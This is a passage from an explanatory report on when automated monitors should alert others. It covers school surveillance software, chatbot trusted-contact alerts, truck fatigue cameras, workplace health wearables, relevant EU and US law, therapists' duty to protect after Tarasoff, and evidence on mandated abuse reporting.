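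If the institute is right that ChatGPT's alerts depend on weeks of history, the system is closer to the experts' view than to the parents'. Waiting for a pattern is reasonable when a teenager keeps writing about being lonely, but much harder to defend when a teenager has said they intend to die.

### What schools have found

American schools have used software like this for longer than chatbot companies have. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, monitors about 6 million students in some 1,500 school districts (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*). Its software scans what students write or search for on school laptops and accounts, day and night. When the software flags something, a Gaggle employee checks it and decides whether to alert the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones the school, and may ask the police to visit the student if nobody answers. GoGuardian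 and Securly sell similar products.

Companies rarely publish their false-alert rates, so the best figures come from school records and meetings. The table combines figures that Bryan and Lurye obtained with others from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

| School district | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Over 1,200 in 10 months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
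| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year | 281 concerned suicide |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 led to involuntary hospitalization |

In Lawrence, only a little over a third of alerts raised a real concern, even though Gaggle's staff are supposed to check each one before it goes out. More than 200 of the false alerts came from homework, and the district later adjusted its settings to reduce them. These figures cover bullying, nudity and violence as well as suicide. They don't include students in danger whom the software failed to flag, because nobody counted them.

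A third is still far better than the roughly 5% in the earlier example of a fall detector that alerts at once. Whether it is good enough depends on what happens to the other two-thirds. In Vancouver, one student had to see the principal about mildly violent imagery in a short story. A counsellor there welcomed such meetings as a chance to get to know students. If every meeting went that well, schools could accept many false alerts.

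Other false alerts did serious harm. Lurye reports that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the software, which is meant to find problems before they become a matter for the police. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* describes parents who had to wake their daughter so that officers could question her about something she had typed, which came from a poem she had written years earlier.

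An accurate alert can also cause harm. At least six students in Vancouver may have been outed to school officials because they wrote about being gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff in Durham found Gaggle helpful, but the board stopped using it in 2023. A company that alerts parents has the same problem, since the way those parents treat a teenager may be the cause of the teenager's despair.

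Keeping the conversation out of the alert reduces this risk. Gaggle sends a screenshot, and for a time anyone with the link could open it. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including writing about depression, heartbreak and eating disorders. Trusted Contact's short message would reveal much less if it went to the wrong person.

Schools also describe alerts that reached someone in time. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counsellor, who gets three or four alerts a month, said families often had no idea that their child was struggling. In another district near Seattle, a student who may have been trafficked asked for help by writing messages on a school account, knowing that staff would read them.

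### Have school alerts reduced suicides?

Gaggle estimates that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, according to News From The States. The company flagged 162 million items for review in that period, or about 28,000 for each life it says it saved. Gaggle can't observe what would have happened without its alerts, so the estimate depends on its own judgement of how many students would have died.

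The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports GoGuardian's claim that youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use its product. Those counties may differ in other ways, such as having more counsellors. The article also describes Neosho, Missouri, which averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted the software and later had none. Two a year is extremely high for a town of about 13,000 people, so the number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The district may also have done other things to prevent suicide after so many deaths.

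Independent researchers have been more cautious. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 report by RAND, a research institute, which found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in January 2025 that there was not enough data to know how well these systems identify students at risk.

Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, points out that sending more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, roughly what one more counsellor would have cost. A counsellor can't read 22,000 students' documents, but could see some of the students the school already knows about.

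When the student chatbot Alongside detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly before it alerts the school, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, gives a crisis line number and helps with a safety plan, while the system notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. The review catches some of the false reassurances that a fall detector would accept, but a student in danger who says no could wait a day for it.

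### Does an alert give people the support that protects them?

OpenAI's main argument for Trusted Contact is that social connection protects people from suicide. Psychologists broadly agree, and the head of the American Psychological Association endorsed the feature on those grounds. But most of the evidence compares people who have close relationships with people who don't. It doesn't show that a message from a company makes a relationship closer, and a badly handled phone call might make someone feel more alone.

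An American trial came closer to testing the idea by randomly assigning 448 teenagers hospitalized for suicide risk to usual care, either alone or with added support from adults they had named. Staff taught those adults how to help and phoned them weekly for three months. King and colleagues reported in 2019 that 2 of the 223 teenagers with this support had died, from any cause, 11 to 14 years later, compared with 13 of the 225 without it.

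That is a large difference, but it comes from only 15 deaths, and the original trial had found no effect on suicide attempts. The named adults also had far more help than a trusted contact, who gets one message and a link to advice. The trial supports letting people choose their own recipients, and it suggests that OpenAI should do more to help those recipients, such as by offering a call with a trained adviser as soon as an alert goes out.

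### Does expecting an alert make people hide their thoughts?

Some students change what they type when they know they are being monitored. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them. These individual accounts don't show how many students in danger stopped writing about it.

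A 1997 experiment gives some idea of how much confidentiality affects teenagers' willingness to talk to a doctor. Ford and colleagues played recordings of a medical appointment to 562 Californian teenagers. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% said they would be willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. In some recordings, the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions, which is closer to how a suicide alert works. Of the teenagers who heard that version, 62% said they would come back for another visit, compared with 72% of those who heard an unconditional promise.

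The teenagers were imagining an appointment, and probably few of them were suicidal at the time. People may also expect less privacy from a chatbot than from a doctor, or may forget that anyone could be reading. So the effect on ChatGPT's users could be larger or smaller than ten percentage points.

How much harm concealment does depends on how much good the alerts do. Suppose that, without alerts, a chatbot's own encouragement leads 10% of users in serious danger to get help. If alerts raised that to 40% of those who still confide in it, more people would get help overall as long as fewer than 75% stopped confiding. But if alerts raised it only to 12%, fewer people would get help once 17% stopped. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

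To measure whether users hide suicidal thoughts after adding a contact, OpenAI would need to count how often they mention suicide before and after, and also ask them whether they had held anything back, in an anonymous survey that could not set off an alert. The count alone wouldn't be enough, because a fall could mean that users feel better or that they have learned to avoid mentioning suicide.

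Trusted Contact is less likely than school software to make people hide suicidal thoughts, because adults who don't want anyone to know can leave the feature off and keep talking to ChatGPT. But an optional feature will also miss many of the people who are most alone. OpenAI should therefore offer it to every new user during set-up, when most are not in crisis, and make it easy to decline.

Alerts to parents are harder to get right, because teenagers can't leave them off and a parent may be part of the problem. One improvement would be to let a teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to be alerted first. The parents could approve the choice in advance and would get the alert if that adult didn't respond quickly. A teenager who would never write something that might reach their father may still be willing to let their aunt know.

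## When should a workplace monitor tell the employer?

An employer can take a sleepy lorry driver off the road within minutes, which a relative or friend usually can't. It can also use the alert to discipline or dismiss the driver, so a false alert can do a lot of harm, and workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to defeat the monitor. But a driver who falls asleep can kill other people, so the decision to tell the employer can't be left entirely to the driver, whereas someone who hides falls at home might be allowed to decide who is told.

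### Fatigue cameras in trucks

The most useful evidence comes from a large Australian freight company that in 2011 began fitting its trucks with cameras made by Seeing Machines. An infrared camera on the dashboard tracks the driver's eyelids and head. When it detects possible fatigue, a reviewer at Seeing Machines watches a three-second clip and decides whether the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds because of fatigue.

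The company introduced the system in three stages. At first the cameras recorded events without alerting anyone. Then the system began alerting drivers with a sound and a vibrating seat. In the third stage, it also notified the company's dispatch centre of each verified event, and dispatchers could ring the driver to recommend a break or send a replacement. Researchers at Monash University later compared the stages, using records from 342 trucks and about 1.1 million hours.

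| Who received alerts | Fatigue events per 1,000 hours | Trips with an event | Reduction after adjustment for hours driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 | 3.74% | – |
| Driver | 17.9 | 1.3% | 66% |
| Driver and company | 1.3 | 0.18% | 94% |

Alerting the company as well as the driver cut events by about five-sixths compared with alerting the driver alone. The driver's alarm sounded for every detection, but the company heard only about those the reviewer had verified. This is sensible because a needless seat vibration does drivers much less harm than a needless call from their employer.

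The comparison was not randomized. Only 16 trucks had data from all three stages, although the results for those trucks were similar. The researchers didn't know who was driving, so the sleepiest drivers may have left or moved to other work. The company already had strong safety programmes. Seeing Machines paid for the research and employed one of the researchers.

The study also can't show why telling the company helped, because the researchers had no record of what the company did after an alert. It may have replaced tired drivers and improved their rosters. Drivers may also have slept more because they feared a reprimand, or learned to avoid detection. Some sunglasses block the camera's infrared light, and the system discards images in which it can't track the eyelids. Nothing suggests that drivers wore such glasses on purpose, but a company that punishes drivers for fatigue events should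 check whether the number of discarded images goes up.

The researchers also had no data on crashes. Fewer long eye closures should mean fewer crashes, but it is hard to say how many fewer. Fatigue contributed to 3.3% of fatal collisions in British police data, a figure that TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* describes as almost certainly too low. The Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* puts the share at a fifth.

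### What other studies add

An earlier study of the same technology, *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), found a 93% reduction in fatigue events across 49 trucks at three South African companies. Drivers and employers there started getting alerts at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of alerting drivers from the effect of alerting employers.

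A later Australian trial did randomize fleet drivers, but it compared an alarm with no alarm, so it doesn't show what telling the employer adds. The Seeing Machines alarm cut fatigue events by 55% and hard braking by 48%, according to *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025) by NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation. Another product, Optalert, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, and its drivers chose to nap more often. These results make the 66% reduction from the driver's alarm more believable, but the evidence for a further gain from telling the company still comes from the unrandomized comparison. In the United States, a research institute did not begin recruiting haulage companies for a before-and-after study of driver-facing cameras until June 2026, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras* (2026).

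An inaccurate monitor may still make drivers safer. In *The impact of heart rate-based drowsiness monitoring on adverse driving events*, Wolkow, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2020) gave 25 Malaysian drivers a wristband that estimated drowsiness from heart rate. Harsh braking fell by about half after the alerts were switched on, even though the wristband had predicted only 6% of harsh braking and acceleration events. Perhaps the alerts reminded drivers to take fatigue seriously. Such a device could be worth giving to drivers, but disciplining anyone based on its readings would be indefensible.

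Cameras can be unreliable too. The cameras at one large logistics company had a high false-alarm rate, according to *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection*. Someone should therefore check the video before an alert goes on a driver's record. This matters more as companies automate their responses. Lockridge (2026), in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*, describes a camera supplier whose AI agents start the follow-up themselves, including recognition for good driving. These agents carry out a process the employer has chosen, unlike AI agents that report wrongdoing on their own initiative. A mistaken warning could lead to a driver losing their job, while mistaken praise does little harm.

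### When should an alert lead to discipline?

In July 2023, a Greyhound coach left an Illinois motorway at about 2 am and hit three parked lorries, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the driver was fatigued. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Motorcoach with Combination Vehicles Parked Along Exit Ramp* (2025), Greyhound was not using its cameras to detect fatigue or to alert drivers in real time.

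The cameras had recorded 71 events involving this driver in the previous year, mostly for following too closely, failing to stop and speeding. Two months before the crash, he had one of the 20 worst violation scores among 1,054 drivers. Greyhound had received this information, but NTSB investigators found no record of any discipline in that year, and the company's manuals had no policy for using the cameras in coaching or discipline.

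The board recommended that Greyhound set a limit on serious violations, then coach and later discipline drivers who exceed it, up to dismissal. That is reasonable for speeding, which a driver can choose to stop, but harder to justify for sleepiness. The board also found that Greyhound's changing schedules had disrupted this man's sleep, though he had contributed by not using the rest facilities the company provided. A driver who expects punishment for being tired is also less likely to admit it before a shift.

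Fatigue data can also show an employer where its rosters are at fault. *Fatigue among heavy vehicle drivers* counted 2,290 fatigue events in more than 140,000 shifts at four companies, or about one every 61 shifts. Nearly two-thirds happened between 6 pm and 6 am, and shifts that began in the afternoon or evening had higher rates than morning ones. A manager can use monthly totals for each shift to change start times, without knowing which drivers were fatigued.

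*Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer, 2019) reports on interviews with nearly 80 people at 12 transport companies. Most drivers preferred systems that report unsafe events over continuous surveillance. Participants also wanted drivers to have a legal right to stop when they felt too tired, and companies to have the power to order a stop. The companies had volunteered and already used the technology, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than most. Still, the two powers complement each other, because the company can end a dangerous trip immediately and the driver can end it first without being punished.

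### Lone workers, heat and private messages

Lone-worker alarms are the easiest workplace monitors to justify. A community nurse or an engineer at a remote site carries a device with an emergency button, which may also send an alert if the wearer misses a check-in or stops moving. The worker wants the help, and the alert reveals little beyond a location and a lack of response. The same device could let a manager track every tea break, so it should share the worker's location only after an alert or a missed check-in.

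Heat-stress wearables estimate strain on the body from signs such as heart rate and skin temperature. A first warning can go to the worker alone, who can drink, rest and find shade. But severe heat illness causes confusion, so a worker may insist on working. If the readings stay high after a warning, the device should alert someone nearby at once.

A supervisor often doesn't need to know who received a warning. If three people in a crew of eight get heat warnings in an hour, the monitor can alert the supervisor that the crew needs a break. This also protects the other five, and it avoids giving the supervisor a list of people who cope badly with heat, which might influence who gets work next summer. If one person is in immediate danger, the alert should identify them.

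Software that reads messages for signs of stress, depression or violent intent is much harder to defend. A manager can't relieve an employee's depression as easily as a dispatcher can take a tired driver off the road, and may later remember the alert when deciding on a promotion. Workplace attacks are also rare, so most alerts about them would be false. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom is planning an attack. Software that clears 99% of harmless people would still flag about 100 of them, and might miss the attacker.

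When a workplace monitor detects possible distress, it should privately offer the worker confidential support instead of alerting the employer. It should tell the employer about an explicit threat against a colleague, because a person can read the message in context and the employer can keep the two people apart.

### What the law allows in 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It covers recruitment as well as employment. It doesn't cover cameras that detect sleepy drivers to prevent accidents, because fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions.

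European Commission guidelines limit the safety part of the exception to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud, and an employer can't reuse the data for another purpose. A system that detects burnout or depression at work remains prohibited, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines.

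The ban prevents an employer from using a headset to infer from a woman's voice that she is depressed, but it doesn't cover software that draws the same conclusion from her emails. EU data protection law still restricts the use of health information, whatever its source. It is unclear whether the ban covers intentions, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them but the ban itself mentions only emotions.

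Systems that the Act permits may still count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Draft Commission guidelines would apply the high-risk label to software that systematically evaluates workers, but not to health and safety monitoring, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A fatigue camera might therefore count as high-risk if its scores also fed into performance reviews.

In the United States, the main federal limit is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers employers with at least 15 employees. An employer may require current employees to have a medical examination, or ask them about a disability, only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employees may also give medical information through a voluntary health programme. The employer must keep medical information obtained in these ways confidential and separate from personnel files. It may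 tell supervisors about necessary work restrictions, and first-aid staff about a condition that might need emergency treatment.

Checking employees' heart rhythm with an employer-issued wearable would probably count as a medical examination. It is less clear whether using a camera to detect closed eyes would count, and the same question could arise for software that looks for depression in messages. State laws add more limits, and Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns haulage companies that wiretap, biometric and notice laws differ from state to state.

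### Supervisor, occupational health or outside dispatcher

Occupational health staff are doctors and nurses who assess whether workers are fit for their jobs. They can examine the medical details and tell the employer only whether the worker may keep working, and with what restrictions.

| Recipient | What they can do | What they need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Stop the work or replace the worker | Who or what must stop | May also control pay, shifts and dismissal |
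| Occupational health | Examine the worker and judge fitness | Readings, symptoms and duties | Often unavailable at night, and the employer pays them |
| Outside dispatcher | Ring the worker and send help | Location and what the device detected | Can't stop a machine or judge fitness |

If a lone worker doesn't answer, the monitor should alert the dispatcher first. It should report a slow change in a worker's health to occupational health, but only after telling the worker. It should alert the supervisor when work must stop immediately, though the supervisor usually needs only an instruction. In the Australian trucks, the camera company's reviewers did part of a dispatcher's job by checking each clip before the employer heard about it.

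A doctor can act as a filter between a monitor and an employer, as happened with the Greyhound driver, who had sleep apnoea, a condition that interrupts breathing during sleep. He used a machine at night that recorded each use, and a doctor reviewed 90 days of its records before certifying him to drive in April 2023. Greyhound wanted drivers who used these machines to do so for at least four hours on 70% of nights. In the two weeks before the crash, he did so on nine of 14 nights (64%), one night short of the target.

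A yearly examination can't catch a change like that. But one night of low use would be a poor reason to alert anyone, and sending nightly records to his manager would reveal when he slept at home. The machine could instead alert the doctor after several weeks of low use.

Small companies may have no occupational health staff, and workers may not trust doctors whom the employer pays. A contract with an outside clinic can help with both problems if it forbids the clinic from sharing diagnoses without consent.

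### A crane operator with an irregular heartbeat

Suppose a crane operator's watch detects a pulse pattern that suggests atrial fibrillation. Most people with this condition don't suddenly collapse, but if the operator did, he could drop a load on someone. In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 stretches of pulse data showed atrial fibrillation, only about 5% of the watch's alerts were correct.

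The other numbers here are invented. If he has the condition, the chance that he collapses during this shift is 1 in 1,000. Preventing a collapse at the controls counts as a benefit of 10,000 units. Taking him off the crane for a shift on full pay counts as a harm of 1 unit if it was unnecessary, and telling his supervisor about a suspected heart problem counts as a harm of 50. Taking him off the crane is then justified if the chance of a collapse during the shift is above about 0.01%, and telling the supervisor is justified if it is above about 0.5%.

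| What is known | Chance of collapse this shift | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| One irregular pulse reading | 0.005% | Ask him privately to take an ECG at the next safe pause |
| An ECG that makes the condition 90% likely | 0.09% | Tell him to stop lifting and contact occupational health |
| The same ECG, and he feels faint | 2% | Tell him to lower the load now, and alert first-aiders and the supervisor |
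| He doesn't respond while a load is in the air | Much higher | Alert the site team to clear the area, and call an ambulance |

The ECG takes only about 30 seconds on many watches. In the second row, the supervisor hears only that the operator can't use the crane until further notice. In the third, the risk is high enough to justify telling the supervisor about the operator's heart, but there is no need to. The first-aiders need the details, but the supervisor only has to get him down safely and find another operator.

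The hardest case is an operator who receives the abnormal ECG result, feels well and refuses to stop. A rule against sending health alerts to an employer without consent would leave the people under the load at risk. The system should tell the supervisor that the operator must not lift, without giving a reason. The supervisor may guess that the reason is medical, but the operator loses much less privacy than if the message included the ECG.

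The operator and his union should agree to these rules before he wears the watch. The rules should include full pay while he waits for an examination and a ban on dismissing him because of an alert alone. If he would lose a week's wages by stopping work, he has a good reason not to wear the watch.

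## What happened when professionals were required to report?

The law often requires therapists, doctors and teachers to report certain dangers even if the person who confided in them objects, so they can't choose their own rules about who gets an alert, as families and employers can. American states have had such laws since the 1960s, so there is some evidence about how many reports the laws produce and whether they deter people from seeking help.

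### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, a student who had turned him down.

Poddar's psychologist, Lawrence Moore, consulted two psychiatrists, who agreed that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police and then wrote to their chief. Officers picked Poddar up, decided that he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The director of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes, and ruled out any further attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to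 share a flat with him near her home, and killed her in October. This account follows her parents' allegations, as summarised in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

Moore's alert was accurate and went to officers who could detain Poddar. But they accepted a reassuring answer, as a fall detector does when someone in trouble says "I'm fine", and nobody warned the people with most reason to be careful.

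The court ruled that the parents could sue the therapists. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should have concluded this by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. The police had no such duty, because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. The court did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

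Psychiatrists' organisations had objected that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt to commit someone as a dangerous sex offender, but it noted that a warning harms a patient far less than confinement does. In the threshold formula, a smaller C likewise justifies acting on a lower probability. The court also said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, because patients make many threats and rarely carry them out.

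Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He opposed holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted but did not, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting violence.

### Warning, protecting and being allowed to speak

The same court first ruled in 1974 that therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case after protests and in 1976 replaced this with a duty to protect. A duty to warn requires the therapist to alert the potential victim and, in some states, the police. A duty to protect also allows other measures, such as admitting the patient to hospital, seeing them more often or getting weapons out of the house. A permission to disclose lets the therapist break confidentiality without penalty but doesn't require it.

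Therapists need to be able to protect a victim without warning them when a warning could make things worse. *The Duty to Protect*, a review written four decades after the ruling, repeats the concern that warnings can inflame a situation and that victims can often do little with them. In California, later court decisions and jury instructions turned the duty to protect back into a duty to warn, according to *Back to the Past in California*. Since 2013 the state has again required only protection, as *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains. Therapists who warn both the victim and the police gain immunity from lawsuits, but they may protect the victim in another way instead.

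In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, Edwards (2011) counted 28 states with a mandatory duty and four more where courts had signalled that they would impose one. Another ten states and Washington, DC, only permitted disclosure. Pabian and colleagues found that 76% of the psychologists they surveyed chose the wrong description of their own state's law.

### How often therapists sent warnings

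San Francisco's therapists sent the police only 337 warnings in the first five years after California wrote the duty to protect into a statute in 1985, according to *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998). In 1988 they sent 81, while the city's hospitals placed 3,777 patients in emergency detention as dangerous to others. Not all of those patients had threatened a particular person, but clinicians seem to have relied mostly on hospital treatment instead of warnings.

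About 14% of the patients reported in these warnings had a later arrest on record. This doesn't mean the other 86% of warnings were false, because about half of the patients went into hospital and the warnings themselves may have prevented some attacks. The police records also don't show whether the arrests were related to the original threats.

A broader duty can produce far more reports. In 2013, New York began requiring mental health professionals to report patients who were likely to seriously harm themselves or others, whether or not they had threatened anyone in particular. The reports put about 75,000 people in a state database meant to keep guns away from them, according to MDedge, a medical news site. A state of New York's size would have taken about 28 years to reach that number at San Francisco's 1990 rate of warnings.

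What the police do with a warning is less certain. *A 20-year follow-up survey of police officers' experience with Tarasoff warnings* (Guina, Dornfeld and Pinals, 2022) covered 88 officers in Michigan. Only 31% said their station had a policy on the warnings, and 10% had heard of the Tarasoff case. Nearly all of those who had received a warning had acted on it, most often by telling other officers. But Michigan has over 17,000 officers, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most. Even a warning that reaches the police may not prevent an attack. James Holmes's psychiatrist had told the police that he was dangerous before he shot dead 12 people in a Colorado cinema in 2012.

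### Did these laws increase homicides?

Edwards tested whether duties to warn had saved lives and found that they had increased homicides. States adopted their laws in different years, so he could use death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to compare the change in each state's homicide rate after its law with changes in other states over the same period. He controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, drugs and police spending.

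In the published version of *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Edwards found that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. In a state of 10 million, that would be about 40 more deaths a year. A 2010 draft put the increase at more than 9%, according to Behar's *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010). The effect was larger for killings by someone the victim knew. Laws that only permitted disclosure had no clear effect. Mandatory duties did not appear to affect manslaughter, robbery or car theft, which suggests that the homicide result did not just reflect a general rise in crime.

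Edwards's explanation is that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists avoid risky patients. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a 1993 survey, 60% had noticed at least some reluctance to discuss sensitive information. He points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted the duty removed.

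An effect of 5% is surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, the laws must have caused one extra killing for every two that recent patients were already committing.

The dates of the laws are also a weak guide to when therapists changed their behaviour. In an early survey, 86% of psychologists knew about the Tarasoff ruling, so many may have become more cautious years before their own state passed a law. Some statutes also limited therapists' liability to explicit threats against identifiable people, which may have reduced the pressure to warn. Economists have since shown that this kind of model can mislead when places adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time.

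Nobody followed individual patients to see whether those who killed had avoided treatment because of the law. The study makes it plausible that concealment cancels some or all of the benefit of warnings, but its 5% figure is too uncertain for setting an AI monitor's threshold.

### Mandated reporting of child and elder abuse

Mandated reporting is a legal duty to tell the authorities about suspected abuse. American doctors described "battered" children in a 1962 article, and by 1967 every state had a mandated reporting law. The first laws mainly covered doctors who saw serious injuries. States later extended the duty to teachers, social workers, childcare staff and others, and expanded it to cover neglect and emotional abuse. By 2016, 18 states required every adult to report.

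Professionals usually must report when they have a reasonable suspicion or belief, even without proof. In most states, knowingly failing to report is a crime punishable by a fine or jail, while people who report in good faith are legally protected if they turn out to be wrong. A teacher who is unsure therefore risks little by reporting and a lot by staying silent. For the teacher, C is close to zero and almost any suspicion is above the threshold, but the family bears most of the harm of a mistaken report.

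People also interpret "reasonable suspicion" very differently. In 2005, Levi and Brown asked 1,249 Pennsylvania paediatricians how likely abuse had to be before they had a reasonable suspicion. About a third chose a probability between 10% and 35%, while 15% wanted at least 75%. A programmer putting the legal standard into software would have to choose a probability, and neither lawmakers nor doctors have agreed on one.

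Most states also require some professionals to report suspected abuse of older or vulnerable adults. The main difference is that an adult who understands the risks can usually refuse the help that the authorities offer. But she can't undo the report, and if her son has been taking her money, he may find out that someone reported him.

The latest national figures for children cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Child Welfare Monitor (2026) gives them as follows.

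| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Referrals to child protection agencies | 4.365 million |
| Reports that agencies investigated or handled through an alternative response | 2,058,720 |
| Children whom agencies judged to be victims | 532,228 |

Agencies turned away just over half of the referrals without any such response. The first and last rows count different things, because one referral can concern several children. The 4.4 million referrals in 2023 involved about 7.8 million children, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. If the ratio of children to referrals was similar in 2024, agencies confirmed abuse or neglect for roughly 7% of the children in referrals.

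### What happened when more people had to report

Requiring every adult to report doesn't seem to uncover more abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used records of 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013 to compare states where everyone must report with states where only some people must. Universal duties weren't linked to identifying more children at risk, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute. The study compared different states in a single year, and those with universal duties may have differed in other ways.

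Child Trends, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about neglect using 2019 data. It found that mandated reporting policies did not improve the accuracy of reports overall, as measured by the share that agencies confirmed.

Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach at Penn State University, was convicted in 2012 of sexually abusing boys over many years, and university officials had known of allegations against him. In response, Pennsylvania required more people to report and toughened the penalties for failing to report. ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023) compared the five years before the change with the five years after. Agencies investigated thousands more children as possible victims of sexual abuse, but the number of confirmed cases did not rise.

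Western Australia had a better result when it introduced a much narrower duty. In 2009 it began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. Mathews and colleagues later found that reports from these professions more than tripled and that confirmed cases roughly doubled. These professions had no such duty before, whereas Pennsylvania extended an existing one. A new duty for people who see children every day may bring in cases that nobody was reporting, while further extensions mostly add weaker suspicions.

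### Who avoids help because of a possible report?

In spring 2015, the US National Domestic Violence Hotline surveyed people who were waiting for an online chat with an adviser. Of 2,462 adult survivors of partner violence, 35% said they had avoided asking someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the violence. They most often avoided asking relatives and friends, followed by doctors and therapists. Among those who gave details, about one in five had not turned to anyone.

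Many of those relatives and friends probably had no duty to report partner violence, although in some states they would have had to report harm to a child. Fear of a report can therefore stop people from confiding in someone who would have kept the secret. A company that promises to alert others only in an emergency could have the same problem if its users don't believe the promise or confuse its rules with another product's.

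About 15% of the survivors had heard a helper warn that what they said might have to be reported, and most of these people then changed what they said. One left out the violence. Among the roughly 8% whose disclosures led to a report, about half said the report had made things much worse, and fewer than 2% said it had made things much better. Some described a partner taking revenge after the police came, and others lost custody of their children.

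These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because people whom a report had made safe were less likely to contact the hotline. But the survey also missed people who were too frightened to contact it. Only about 40% of those invited answered the survey.

*Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence* (Jordan and Pritchard, 2018) surveyed 388 women who had used shelters in Kentucky. Few opposed the laws outright, but nearly two in five said they would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known that staff would report them. As with the older people who accepted a future handover to their carers, approval in a survey doesn't prove that people will keep confiding once the rule applies to them.

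### The case for requiring reports

Defenders of mandated reporting argue that an outsider has to speak for an abused child. Unlike an adult, a baby can't decide whether to ask for help, and an older child may depend on the abuser for food and a home, or may not know that what is happening is wrong. If teachers were free to choose whether to report, some would stay silent to avoid an awkward conversation with a parent.

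An unconfirmed report of child abuse or neglect isn't necessarily false. Agencies often lack evidence because nobody saw what happened or the child is too young or scared to talk. In 2005, Hussey and colleagues compared eight-year-olds with confirmed and unconfirmed reports and found similar behavioural and developmental problems in both groups. Some of the unconfirmed reports were presumably correct, though poverty could also have caused problems in both groups. The share of reports that agencies confirm is therefore a poor measure of the share that are correct.

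This is a strong argument for requiring a teacher to report a child's bruises and frightened account of how they happened. It is a much weaker argument for requiring everybody to report any suspicion, because confirmed cases did not rise when reporting duties were expanded, either in the studies of universal duties or in Pennsylvania.

### What would change if the reporter were a machine
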